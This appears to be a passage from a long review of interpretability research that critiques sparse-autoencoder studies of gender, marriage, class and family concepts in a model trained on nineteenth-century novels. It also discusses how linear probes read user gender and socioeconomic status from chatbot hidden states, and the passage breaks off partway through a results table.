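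For every prompt, they recorded which features became active and how strongly. They then discarded most of the features with a selectivity filter, keeping only those that reached an activation above 5.0 and fired on 5 to 150 of the 665 prompts. This removed features that hardly ever respond or that respond to nearly everything, such as one for the start of a sentence.

The next step was to measure how well each remaining feature picks out each concept. An invented example with five prompts shows how this works. Suppose a feature has these activations:

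| Prompt | Activation | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old gentleman | 9 | yes | no |
| The girl | 7 | no | yes |
| His wife | 6 | yes | yes |
| Two brothers | 2 | yes | no |
| A large fortune | 0 | no | no |

Average precision, or AP, measures whether the prompts with a given label come near the top of this ranking. The documentation for scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a widely used programming library, defines it as

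$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

Precision, $P_n$, is the share of the first $n$ prompts that have the label. Recall, $R_n$, is the share of all labelled prompts that appear among the first $n$. Recall rises only at a labelled prompt, so the other rows add nothing to the sum.

For "male", the labelled prompts are in positions 1, 3 and 4. Precision at those positions is 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and recall rises by a third each time, so the AP is (1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.81. For "female", the labelled prompts are in positions 2 and 3, where precision is 1/2 and 2/3, so the AP is (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58. A perfect ranking would score 1 for either concept.

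Mahran and Simbeck also compared how often a feature fires with and without the concept:

$$\Delta P = \frac{\text{firings on prompts with the concept}}{\text{prompts with the concept}} - \frac{\text{firings on other prompts}}{\text{other prompts}}$$

If an activation above 5 counts as firing, the toy feature fires on two of the three male prompts and one of the other two, a difference of 0.67 − 0.50 = 0.17. It fires on both female prompts and one of the other three, a difference of 1.00 − 0.33 = 0.67. By this measure the feature matches "female" better, although its AP is higher for "male".

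The study uses AP to settle such cases. The difference in firing rates only has to be above zero, so a feature that fires on 11% of family prompts and 10% of all others would pass. Among the concepts that pass, the one with the highest AP becomes the feature's primary concept, and the runner-up becomes its secondary concept if its score is high enough. The toy feature would be a "male" feature with "female" as its secondary concept, though "male" applies to more of the prompts and so scores higher by chance.

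Polarity measures how far the primary concept is ahead:

$$\text{Polarity} = \frac{\mathrm{AP}_{\text{primary}} - \mathrm{AP}_{\text{secondary}}}{\mathrm{AP}_{\text{primary}} + 10^{-9}}$$

The tiny number in the denominator only prevents division by zero. For the toy feature, polarity is (0.81 − 0.58) / 0.81, or about 0.28. A feature with no secondary concept has a polarity of 1, and one that fits two concepts equally well has a polarity of 0. The paper also sorts features into "dominant", "two-strong" and "leaning" types, but its printed cut-offs overlap, and the results mostly use polarity itself.

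The formula can also be used to calculate a feature's secondary score from its primary score and polarity. Feature 1773 in layer 7 has "male" as its primary concept, with an AP of 0.67, and "family" as its secondary concept, with a polarity of 0.63. Its secondary score is therefore 0.67 × (1 − 0.63), or about 0.25. The feature is far better at finding male prompts than family prompts, but its score for family is still higher than the average AP of layer 7 features for their *primary* concept, which is 0.223.

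### How many features, and for what

The filter left few features in the early layers and many more in the later ones.

| Layer | Features in the SAE | Selective features | Mean AP | Mean polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,688 | 4 | 0.223 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 2,688 | 9 | 0.265 | 0.407 |
| 3 | 3,584 | 20 | 0.244 | 0.328 |
| 4 | 3,584 | 34 | 0.247 | 0.266 |
| 5 | 3,584 | 62 | 0.238 | 0.268 |
| 6 | 4,480 | 105 | 0.228 | 0.239 |
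| 7 | 4,480 | 147 | 0.223 | 0.220 |
| 8 | 4,480 | 142 | 0.222 | 0.230 |

That makes 523 selective features out of 29,568, or just under 2%. Mahran and Simbeck conclude that the later layers are denser in features for social concepts. SAE size can't account for much of the increase, since it grows by two thirds while the number of selective features grows more than thirtyfold.

The fixed threshold of 5.0 may account for more of the rise. Between layers 2 and 8, the cosine similarity of the reconstructions hardly changes, but their squared error grows from 0.20 to 1.67. The values in the hidden states are therefore probably well over twice as large in layer 8 as in layer 2. If the activations grow with them, a feature in layer 8 can pass the threshold more easily. Measuring how much of the rise is real would require a threshold adjusted to each layer.

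The paper also describes the early layers as having few but relatively pure features, with more mixing later. The fall in polarity from 0.407 in layer 2 to about 0.22 at the end fits this description. Layer 1 is an exception, with the lowest polarity of all, but its average covers only four features and means very little.

AP scores of 0.22 and 0.23 are low partly because features are often narrower than concepts. Suppose that 100 of the 665 prompts are about marriage, and a feature responds only to 20 of them, perhaps those with the word "bride". Every prompt it responds to is about marriage, but it can't rank the other 80 marriage prompts above the unrelated ones, because all of them have an activation of zero. Its AP would be 0.32 by scikit-learn's formula. A feature can therefore score low because it responds to a mix of unrelated prompts, or because it represents something more specific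 than the label.

Gender accounts for the largest group of features. "Female" is the primary concept of 121 features, "marriage" of 80, "family" of 77 and "male" of 74. These four concepts account for two thirds of all the selective features, and the other seven account for the rest. "Scandal" has only one feature. "Wealth" is rarely a primary concept but is the fourth most common secondary one.

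The model has more female features than male ones, but the male features are less mixed with other concepts. The best detector in the study is feature 4328 in layer 6, which has an AP of 0.74 for "male" and no secondary concept. Six of the seven highest-scoring features listed in the paper are male. The other is a layer 7 feature for "family", with an AP of 0.56 and "female" as its secondary concept. Mahran and Simbeck report that only a few female features are free of other concepts.

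Both genders have a mean AP above 0.30, compared with about 0.27 for marriage and family. The polarity figures differ more. Family features have an average polarity of 0.14, so the secondary concept typically scores about 86% as high as "family" does. Such features are hard to interpret. For example, a feature that responds to "mother" and "daughter" but not to "uncle" would produce this pattern, and could be labelled either "family" or "female". Marriage features are somewhat clearer, with an average polarity of 0.28.

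The results for "society" were also fairly strong. Mahran and Simbeck take this to mean that the model represents broad social structures more coherently than private feelings, since "emotion" and "love" have fewer and less selective features. They add that "society" was one of the hardest concepts to express in a short prompt, so the label may cover a mixture of things.

### Which concepts share features

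The study's main claims about the novels are based on features associated with two concepts. For each layer, Mahran and Simbeck drew a network with concepts as points and lines joining concepts that share features, with thicker lines for more shared features. Some links come partly from the wording of the prompts, since any feature that responds to "His wife" will tend to link marriage with both genders.

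The layer 1 network is tiny, with only four selective features. "Female" is in the middle, next to family and marriage. By layer 4, 16 of the 55 possible pairs of concepts are linked. Female, male, family and marriage form a cluster, and the first links to wealth, scandal, society and emotion appear. Layer 4 has 34 selective features, so on average each linked pair is based on at most two of them. In layer 8 almost all the concepts are connected, and marriage has become the main link between the cluster and the other concepts, especially wealth and society. Duty is linked to marriage and emotion. Love and marriage share few features, and class and scandal are at the edge of the network.

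The cluster of gender, family and marriage persists through all eight layers. Mahran and Simbeck think it reflects how central these themes are to the novels. They cite Dorothea Brooke in *Middlemarch*, whose marriage shows the tension between duty, family standing and expectations of women, and Helen in *The Tenant of Wildfell Hall*, whose abusive marriage they read as a case of family obligations trapping women in ruinous matches. This reading is plausible, but it would fit many other books as well. Words like "husband", "mother" and "son" indicate both gender and a family tie in any kind of English, so a model trained on newspapers would very probably have such a cluster too.

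The link from marriage to wealth and society is more specific to this corpus, where marriage is an economic decision, especially for women. Mahran and Simbeck point to the character in *Pride and Prejudice* who accepts a proposal for financial security, and to *Jane Eyre*, where an inheritance gives the heroine independence and allows her a more equal marriage. A modern corpus might well show a weaker link between marriage and money, but they did not train a second model to compare.

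They explain the weak link between marriage and love in the same way. They argue that people at the time saw marriage as rational and stabilising and love as unreliable, and that *Middlemarch* separates love from the idea of a good match.

Many readers of Austen would object to the network's lack of a strong link between love and marriage. In *Pride and Prejudice*, the heroine turns down the man her friend accepts for security, and later marries for love. Jane Eyre refuses a suitor who does not love her and goes back to the man who does. But these two novels could illustrate a strong link just as well as a weak one. The result could also be due to "love" having only a few weak features of its own, which gave it little chance of a strong link with anything.

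"Female" is linked to nearly every other major concept, while "male" has the purest features but fewer links, many of which lead back to "female". Mahran and Simbeck speculate that this is because the novels take a woman's point of view and often describe men from outside. A heroine is present when people talk about money, duty, scandal and feeling, so the words for women appear in all these contexts, while a male character may appear mainly as someone she observes.

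The results for class are surprisingly poor for a corpus that includes *North and South* and *Mary Barton*, two novels about mill owners and workers. The paper attributes the poor results for both class and scandal to the prompts, because both ideas are broad and people disagree about which phrases express them. That is probably right, at least for class. Novelists of the period seldom use the word and instead convey rank through titles, houses, accents and who calls on whom, which a prompt of a few words can hardly reproduce. Kozlowski and colleagues had similar trouble with word vectors, where a direction built from words about money agreed only moderately with people's judgements of class.

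Mahran and Simbeck name duty among the themes that all ten authors share, with *Middlemarch* as one of their examples, but it still has few features and appears mostly in combination with other concepts. Duty in these books usually concerns a particular person, such as a father or husband, so it may be hard for an SAE to separate from family and marriage.

### The earlier version, with Austen alone

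The first version of the study trained its model on seven works by Austen and tested the features with 318 sentences. As in the later version, class was marginal. In the last layer, it was connected only to wealth. Both versions therefore suggest that the model represents class mainly as money, if at all.

In the first version, "male" was the hub of the last layer, the concept with links to most of the others. In the second, "female" is the hub and "male" is isolated. The corpus and the test sentences both changed between versions, so it is impossible to tell which caused the reversal. It could also be ordinary variation from retraining the model or the SAE. The reversal doesn't fit well with the explanation from narrative perspective, because Austen's novels also follow their heroines, so "female" should have been the hub in the first version too.

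The first version also included an ablation test, which the second leaves out. The test comes from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, who designed it to measure how well an SAE separates similar concepts. They call it Targeted Probe Perturbation. The researcher trains one probe for each concept on the model's hidden states, then ablates the features for a single concept and checks all the probes again. If the features are specific, only the matching probe should get worse. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, gives the score as

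$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \mathrm{mean}_{i=j}\left(A_{i,j} - A_j\right) - \mathrm{mean}_{i\neq j}\left(A_{i,j} - A_j\right)$$

Here $A_j$ is the normal accuracy of the probe for concept $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after ablating the features for concept $i$. If removing the "male" features lowers the "male" probe's accuracy from 90% to 80% and every other probe's by one point, the "male" probe has lost nine points more than the others. This is good evidence that the features carry information about men in particular. If every probe had lost ten points, the ablation would only have damaged the hidden states in general.

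The first version reports drops in accuracy of 0.87% and 10.7%. The smaller drop is negligible, amounting to about three sentences if the probes were tested on all 318. The larger drop is a real effect, but how much it shows about a concept depends on how the other probes' accuracy changed at the same time.

 

The probes read the hidden state directly, so even a large drop in their performance wouldn't show whether the model writes differently about men once the features are removed. The second version has no intervention, and its findings are based on which features fire for which prompts.

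## What the novel study can and cannot show about its corpus

When Mahran and Simbeck find a feature that responds to both marriage and wealth, they take it as a sign that the novels connect the two. They may be right, but the feature could have other explanations. Their prompts may mention marriage and money together, the feature may match both labels by chance, or it may be specific to one training run of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). The study doesn't check these possibilities, though most would take little compute to test with a model this small.

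### The chance level of average precision

In each layer, the selective features have a mean average precision (AP) of between 0.22 and 0.27. Whether that is good depends on how many of the 665 prompts have the label in question. Suppose a feature's activations have nothing to do with marriage. Marriage prompts are then scattered evenly through its ranking, and wherever one stops counting, their expected share is the same as in the whole set. AP is an average of such shares, so for a concept $c$ with $n_c$ labelled prompts,

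$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{AP}_c] \approx \frac{n_c}{665}$$

Mahran and Simbeck call the prompts balanced across the eleven concepts but don't give the counts. If every prompt had exactly one label, each concept would cover about 60 prompts and the chance level would be 0.09. The chance level would rise to 0.18 with an average of two labels per prompt, and to 0.27 with three, as "His wife" has. So the layer means could be anywhere from no better than chance to nearly three times the chance level.

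The chance level for AP is higher for more common labels, but this hardly matters for the best features. The one with an AP of 0.74 for "male" would be well above chance even if half the prompts had that label. The chance level matters more when comparing concepts. "Male" and "female" features have a higher mean AP than marriage and family features, but this could simply be because gender is probably the more common label. A prompt about a wife, a son or a gentleman gets a gender label whatever else it is about.

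Picking the best of eleven concepts for each feature raises the scores further. If a feature responds to 20 prompts for reasons unrelated to any concept, and each label covers 15% of the prompts, then on average three of the 20 will have the label "wealth", and there is about a 7% chance that six or more will. If the labels are independent, there is about a 54% chance that at least one of the eleven will reach six. The study chooses each feature's concept and scores the feature on the same prompts, so its AP values include some of this luck. Choosing the concept on half the prompts and scoring it on the other half would remove it. Alternatively, shuffling the labels among the prompts a few hundred times and repeating the whole procedure each time would show how many "marriage" features turn up by chance.

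Common labels also have an advantage. A feature that responds to prompts at random has an AP close to $n_c/665$ for every concept, so it will usually score highest on the most common label. If that label is "female", this may explain some of the 121 "female" features and some of the links between "female" and nearly every other concept. It probably doesn't explain all of them, but the label counts are needed to tell how many it does.

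### What a two-word prompt tests

A feature that responds only to the word "wife" would link marriage with gender regardless of the text the model learned from. To show that a feature represents the idea of marriage, one would want it to respond to a passage about a proposal that uses none of the usual words for marriage.

The link between marriage and wealth could come from the prompts, though it can't come from a definition. Mahran and Simbeck chose the novels for their themes and then wrote prompts to match, so their prompts may combine marriage with money more often than with love. Any feature that responded to those prompts would then match both labels. Counting how many marriage prompts are also labelled "wealth" and how many are labelled "love" would settle this in a few minutes.

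A more important comparison is with the novels themselves. A simple count could show how often words for marriage and words for money appear in the same passage, relative to what one would expect if they were unrelated:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{P(\text{marriage and money})}{P(\text{marriage}) \times P(\text{money})}$$

If, for example, 10% of passages mentioned marriage and 20% mentioned money, 2% would mention both by chance. If 5% actually did, the ratio of observed to expected would be 2.5. The same calculation for marriage and love would show whether the weak link between them in the model reflects the books. If the counts matched the features throughout, the features would accurately summarize which words appear together, but counting the words would be more direct. Disagreements would be more interesting, because the model might have learned a connection that the novelists make without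 using the obvious words. The study's only outside check is literary criticism, whereas Garg and colleagues could compare their word vectors with the census, and Kozlowski and colleagues could compare theirs with a survey.

*Sparse Autoencoders Are Topic Models* gives some theoretical support for this kind of comparison. It derives the SAE training objective from an extended version of latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard statistical method that groups words into themes by which documents they appear in together. On this view, features are thematic components of the text. An ordinary topic model of the 37 novels would then be a natural alternative to the SAE, and it would not need a language model.

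Mahran and Simbeck defend the dependence on prompts as a feature of the method. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the list omits religion or politics, but it leaves open whether different prompts for the *same* concepts would give different results. Pollsters also choose their own questions, but they check whether rewording them changes the answers.

### From a male hub to a female hub

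The two versions of the study come close to such a check, and their results disagree. The hub of the last layer's network was "male" in the Austen version and "female" in the later one. But the two versions used different sets of novels, prompts, models, concept lists ("scandal" replaced "reputation") and rules for assigning concepts to features, so the reversal can't be traced to any one of these changes.

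The old assignment rule was especially sensitive to how common each label was. For each feature, Mahran and Simbeck took the ten sentences with the highest activations. A concept became primary if at least four of the ten had its label, and secondary if at least three did. If a feature responded to sentences at random, a label that covers 30% of the sentences would appear on at least four of the ten about 35% of the time, compared with about 1% for a label that covers 10%. A hub could therefore mostly reflect which label was most common. If "male" was the most common label in the old set and "female" in the new one, that alone could have moved the hub, regardless of what the novels contain.

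The Austen version also compared concepts in a way that avoids this rule. Mahran and Simbeck averaged the feature activations over all the sentences for each concept, then computed the cosine similarity between each pair of averages. In layer 6 every pair scored above 0.89. By layer 12 the scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.92, with wealth and class at 0.92 and emotion and love at 0.91. Class looks isolated in the count of features assigned to two concepts, but by this measure it is very close to wealth. The high scores in layer 6 probably mean little, because any feature that is active on most sentences makes all the averages more alike.

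### Sparse autoencoders on random models

An SAE can find sensible-looking features in a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then replaced the models' parameters with random numbers and trained new SAEs on the randomized models. They had a large language model describe a sample of 100 features from each SAE, then tested whether each description predicted which words would activate the feature.

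In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers replaced each word's usual list of numbers in the trained model with fresh random ones, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the scores overlapped because a random network still receives the same list of numbers every time "wife" appears. It passes some trace of that list through its layers, so an SAE can learn a feature for "wife".

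Features in the random models tended to respond to one word or a few. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. These two kinds of feature are hard to tell apart using very short prompts. A version of the novel-trained model with random parameters might therefore produce its own "female", "marriage" and "family" features, and links between them. It would probably produce fewer good ones, because the novel-trained model is near the small end of the range Heap and colleagues studied, where they found a clearer gap between trained and random versions. Running Mahran and Simbeck's prompts through such a model would show how many of the 523 selective features depend on training on the novels.

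Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only slightly from their random starting points. These SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions fit the features, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding known concepts with single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. Good scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts the model uses.

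The same researchers also built artificial hidden states from 3,200 known directions to test how many the SAEs would recover. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the directions. The fourth type, TopK, which Mahran and Simbeck use, recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common directions. This is a reason to be careful about the lack of features for scandal in the novel-trained model. Scandals may matter a lot to these plots but take up few sentences, in which case an SAE could easily miss them.

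### Whether a second run would find the same features

SAE training starts from random numbers set by a "seed". In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They counted a feature as shared if its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features on Pythia-160M, which is about the size of the novel-trained model, and 30% on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the others, and some of these were easy to interpret.

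Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got a higher figure from 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2, where a feature reappeared on average in about 75% of the other runs. They compared only the decoder directions, which is a looser test, and used a different model and a smaller SAE. Most features reappeared in either nearly all of the other runs or almost none. The unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions and often responded to surface details. Their descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

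It is hard to say how much the novel study's SAEs would agree across training runs. They have fewer than 5,000 features each, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller SAEs agree more, but they are also TopK SAEs, which agreed less than older designs. The small corpus is another concern. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens and checked how many features from the smaller runs matched those from the largest. For one type of SAE on Google's Gemma-2-2B, strict matches rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. The novels contain about 7.6 million. The 2% figure doesn't apply directly, because Gemma is a much larger model and Mahran and Simbeck could pass over the same text up to 500 times.

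Other measures do not reveal this problem. Ghosh and colleagues found that reconstruction was already close to its best at 5 million tokens, so the novel study's good cosine similarities are not evidence that its features are stable. Scores on Targeted Probe Perturbation, the ablation test from the Austen version, also barely changed with the amount of data.

An unstable feature can still be meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable features rarely came back, but together they covered much the same region of the space in every run. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. Some concepts, such as temperature or age, form a curve in the hidden states, and an SAE can cover a curve with several features that each respond to one stretch of it. There are many equally good ways to divide the curve, so different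 runs may divide it differently. Rank in a nineteenth-century novel, from labourer to duke, might be a concept of this kind. If so, the model could represent class quite well even though no single feature matches the label "class".

The broad cluster of gender, family and marriage would probably survive retraining, because it rests on many features in every layer. Links that rest on one or two features are much less likely to survive. A new run could also replace a lost feature with another that links the same two concepts, so the best test is to repeat the whole study and redraw the networks. The training runs were short, so ten repetitions would be practical.

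### Other routes from text to model

The novel study has only one corpus per version, so it can't show how different books would change the features. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) compared seven corpora, one per decade, in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*. They collected 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019 and fine-tuned three large models on each decade separately, which means they trained already finished models further on the new text. They then asked each model to complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is" and had GPT-4 classify the person described.

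The chief executive was a woman in 8% of completions from the 1950s model and 22% from the 2010s model. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that third-wave feminism may explain the rise from 4% in the 1980s to 12% in the 1990s. But each figure comes from 50 completions, so that is a rise from two women to six, which could easily be chance. The fall in male chief executives, from 60% in the 1950s to 36% in the 1990s, is harder to attribute to chance.

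Because the models for every decade start from the same base model, differences between decades should come from the books or from random variation in training and sampling. The absolute levels of bias are less informative, since the base models had already learned from a huge amount of modern text. Between 59% and 92% of each decade's titles are also in Books3, a collection developers have used to train language models, so the base models may have seen many of the same novels. Madhusudan and colleagues tested for this by fine-tuning one model separately on titles inside and outside Books3, and concluded that the biases come mainly from the books. Their method measures only what the models write, so it gives no information about hidden states.

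In *Disentangling language change* (2025), Matthews, Dubreuil and colleagues did examine hidden states, and they used real sentences, whereas Mahran and Simbeck used invented prompts. They followed the French word *indigène* ("indigenous" or "native"), which became a legal category for colonial subjects, through 210,305 sentences from books published between 1825 and 1950. They ran each sentence through CamemBERT, a modern French language model, took the hidden state for *indigène*, and trained SAEs on these hidden states. Because the same language model processed every sentence, changes over time must come from the sentences.

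They expected the word to refer more to plants and animals in the early nineteenth century and more to people, law and the army later, and the features supported this. The further apart two periods were, the more their patterns of active features differed. Simple averages of the hidden states hardly differed between periods, so the SAE revealed differences that averaging missed.

The feature labels are less certain. GPT-4o described each of the 4,096 features in the best SAE. A smaller model then tested each description on only six sentences, three that activated the feature and three that did not. Matthews and colleagues classed 281 features as highly interpretable. Random yes-or-no guessing would get all six sentences right for about 64 of the 4,096 features, so some of the 281 may have passed by luck.

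Some work on gender and jobs examines the training data directly. Mahran and Simbeck cite *How far can bias go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024), which traces bias from a model's initial training data to its later behaviour. According to them, such analyses find that gendered job associations in large datasets reappear in the models' outputs and sometimes become stronger. Measuring the text and the model separately can reveal such a change, and would be much easier for 37 novels than for a dataset taken from the web.

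## Reading gender, class, family and duty from general-purpose models

Researchers who probe the general-purpose models behind chatbots are usually more interested in what a model has learned about the people it describes or talks to than in its training text. A chatbot whose hidden states contain the user's gender or income could use that information in its answers. Most of the evidence comes from linear probes, which can reach high accuracy for uninteresting reasons.

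### Controls for probes

Suppose a researcher wants to probe a chatbot's hidden states for the user's gender. For each labelled conversation, she saves one hidden state per layer, either the average over all tokens or the state at a single token. She trains a probe for each layer on 80% of the conversations and tests it on the other 20%. To interpret a score of 90%, she needs to know what a probe would have scored without learning anything about gender.

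The simplest baseline for a model's accuracy is always guessing the most common label. For *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) collected 8,992 letters for applicants to an American medical residency and replaced male words with female ones. They then trained three language models to recover the applicant's gender. This training changes the models themselves, so it isn't probing, but the accuracy needs the same comparison. The best accuracy was 68%, but 69% of the letters were for men, so always guessing "male" would have done slightly better. The letters may well contain subtler cues, such as "emotional" and "humanitarian" for women, but the accuracy doesn't show that they do. The researchers rightly put more weight on a score that counts both genders equally.

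Memorization is harder to rule out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can do well on this control task only by recognizing each word and remembering its label. They then defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

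In a part-of-speech test on ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A probe with an extra layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because it learned even the random labels almost as well. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

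The same check would work for gender. Suppose all the examples use "wife", "aunt", "husband" or "uncle", and a coin flip puts "wife" and "uncle" in group A and the other two in group B. If the test sentences use the same four words, a probe with thousands of weights could probably learn A and B about as well as female and male, so selectivity would be close to zero. Testing on new words, such as "niece" and "nephew", would also expose the problem, because labels memorized for the original four words would not help the probe classify new ones.

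Shuffling the labels of whole texts is a different check, although some researchers also call the resulting gap selectivity. No probe can predict random labels for texts it hasn't seen, so this baseline should be close to chance however much the probe memorizes. The check can therefore reveal a faulty test, but it can't show whether the probe has memorized words.

In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) had Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, write 270 introductions to research articles in the role of a British or a Chinese academic. As controls, they shuffled the labels 100 times, trained a separate classifier on the words of the finished texts, and tested whether a probe trained on one family of prompts worked on another. Their nationality probe was 96.8% accurate at the best layer. But each prompt stated the nationality, and attention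 can carry that information into any later token, so the probe may have detected little more than what the prompt stated. Jackson and colleagues found no significant differences between the nationalities in the full texts.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for giving a word the same label every time it appears, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb. It argues that this rewards pure memorization and makes the task unlike real language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one could transmit the labels to someone who already had the hidden states. This measure reflects both the final accuracy and how hard the labels are to learn.

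### Word vectors as a baseline

A probe can pass all these checks and still detect only which words tend to occur together. Barenholtz (2026) tested for this in *World Properties without World Models* by rerunning published probing studies with word vectors in place of hidden states. This method averages the fixed vectors of the words in a text, ignoring their order and context, and trains the same kind of probe on the averages. If the averages do as well as the hidden states, the probe's success is no evidence that the model has computed anything beyond word associations.

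Barenholtz tested averaged word vectors on four cases. The vectors explained 50–59% of the variation in the locations of about 40,000 places, compared with about 87% for hidden states from Llama-2-7B. They explained 42–57% of the variation in the years historical figures died, compared with 78% for the hidden states. They also separated sentences about pain from similar sentences without it, scoring a randomly chosen pain sentence above a randomly chosen control 85–88% of the time, where chance is 50%. The range for 25 language models was 91–100%.

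The fourth case, emotions, is the most relevant to social concepts. A language model wrote stories about characters feeling one of twelve emotions and was told never to name the emotion. Word vectors still identified the right emotion 41–51% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. In a separate set of real online comments, removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the scores by only about one point. Stories about grief share vocabulary even if the word "grief" never appears, so banning the obvious words doesn't rule out word associations as the explanation.

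The language models did have an advantage, and Barenholtz doesn't conclude that they lack deeper representations. Much of the advantage came from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century, which richer word associations might also do. Fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which avoid confusion between people with the same name, nearly matched Llama-2-7B on years of death (80% against 82%) but were still clearly behind on places. The comparison is also limited because Llama-2-7B was the largest model tested and a baseline of this kind can't show what a model uses.

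Barenholtz didn't test gender or class. But word vectors match people's ratings of both, more closely for gender, so word associations alone probably set a high baseline. Better tests would use cases where those associations suggest the wrong answer. For example, most people who write "my husband" are women, so a probe that correctly identifies the writer as a man from a message about his husband would have to detect more than which words usually appear together.

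### A dashboard of the user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built the best-known probes for what a chatbot has inferred about its user. They worked with Llama-2-Chat-13B, now an old model. Few conversations with labelled users existed, so they had GPT-3.5 and the Llama model write 13,900 by playing particular kinds of people. They added "I think the gender of this user is", or the same phrase with another attribute, to the end of each conversation and probed the hidden state of the last token.

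| Attribute | Groups | Conversations | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Child, adolescent, adult, older adult | 4,000 | 98% |
| Gender | Male, female | 2,400 | 94% |
| Education | Some schooling, high school, college and beyond | 4,500 | 96% |
| SES | Lower, middle, upper | 3,000 | 97% |

These are accuracies on the 20% of conversations held out from training. The main results include no shuffled-label or word-vector baseline. Chen and colleagues argue that the probes don't simply pick up the raw text, because accuracy generally rises from layer to layer. This is weak evidence, because the last token they probed is the same word in every conversation and so carries no information about the user before the first layer. Accuracy would have to rise from chance as attention brought in information from the conversation, even if that information were only a list of the words in it.

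The conversations also contained plenty of clues to the user's gender. When GPT-4 guessed the intended gender from the text alone, it matched the label 93% of the time, about as often as the probe did. A model asked to play a male user may well do so by talking about stereotypically male things. If so, the gender probe is partly detecting stereotypes.

In a more realistic test, 19 people chatted with the model about an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan while a dashboard displayed the probes' readings. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. A dashboard that always showed "adult", "college and beyond" and "female" would have been right about 86% of the time, because all 19 participants had a college degree, almost certainly all were in the adult age group, and 11 were women. The real dashboard could also show "unknown", which put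 it at a disadvantage in this comparison. Averaged over all turns, the readings were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Chen and colleagues didn't ask participants about SES, so they could not check the SES readings against real people.

One man saw that the dashboard listed him as female while the chatbot was suggesting dresses. The label was wrong about him but may have matched what the model had inferred. Accuracy measures agreement with the user's true gender, so it is difficult to tell from accuracy alone whether an error came from the probe or from the model's inference.

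The probes that read an attribute most accurately were less effective for steering. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes on the last token of the user's message. For gender, these were less accurate than the original probes (91% against 94%), but steering with them changed the answers as intended in 93% of test questions, compared with 80% for the originals.

### When hobbies outweigh what the user said

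Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, separated explicit statements from stereotypes. They trained their probes only on introductions such as "Hi, I'm a wife" or "Hello, I am a person with low income", plus greetings that reveal nothing, so the probes could also predict "no information". They used the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Probe accuracy reached 100% in all three models by the middle layers.

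That 100% means little because the introductions are very repetitive. The gender probe's examples combine 21 descriptions, such as "a wife" and "an uncle", with about 40 greetings. If the same descriptions appeared in both the training and test portions, the probe could have scored 100% by memorizing them. The more interesting results come from conversations that contain none of these descriptions.

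In those conversations, the user opened with a plain greeting and then asked for advice over six rounds. The questions were about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were either neutral or stereotypically associated with a group. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the probe then predicted that group.

| Model | Group | Neutral topics | Stereotyped topics |
|---|---|---|---|
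| Gemma | Female | 35.6% | 92.6% |
| Gemma | Male | 60.6% | 71.9% |
| Gemma | High SES | 19.3% | 66.1% |
| Gemma | Low SES | 77.0% | 85.8% |
| Llama | Female | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| Llama | Male | 0.3% | 10.9% |
| Llama | High or low SES | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo | Female | 0.0% | 0.0% |
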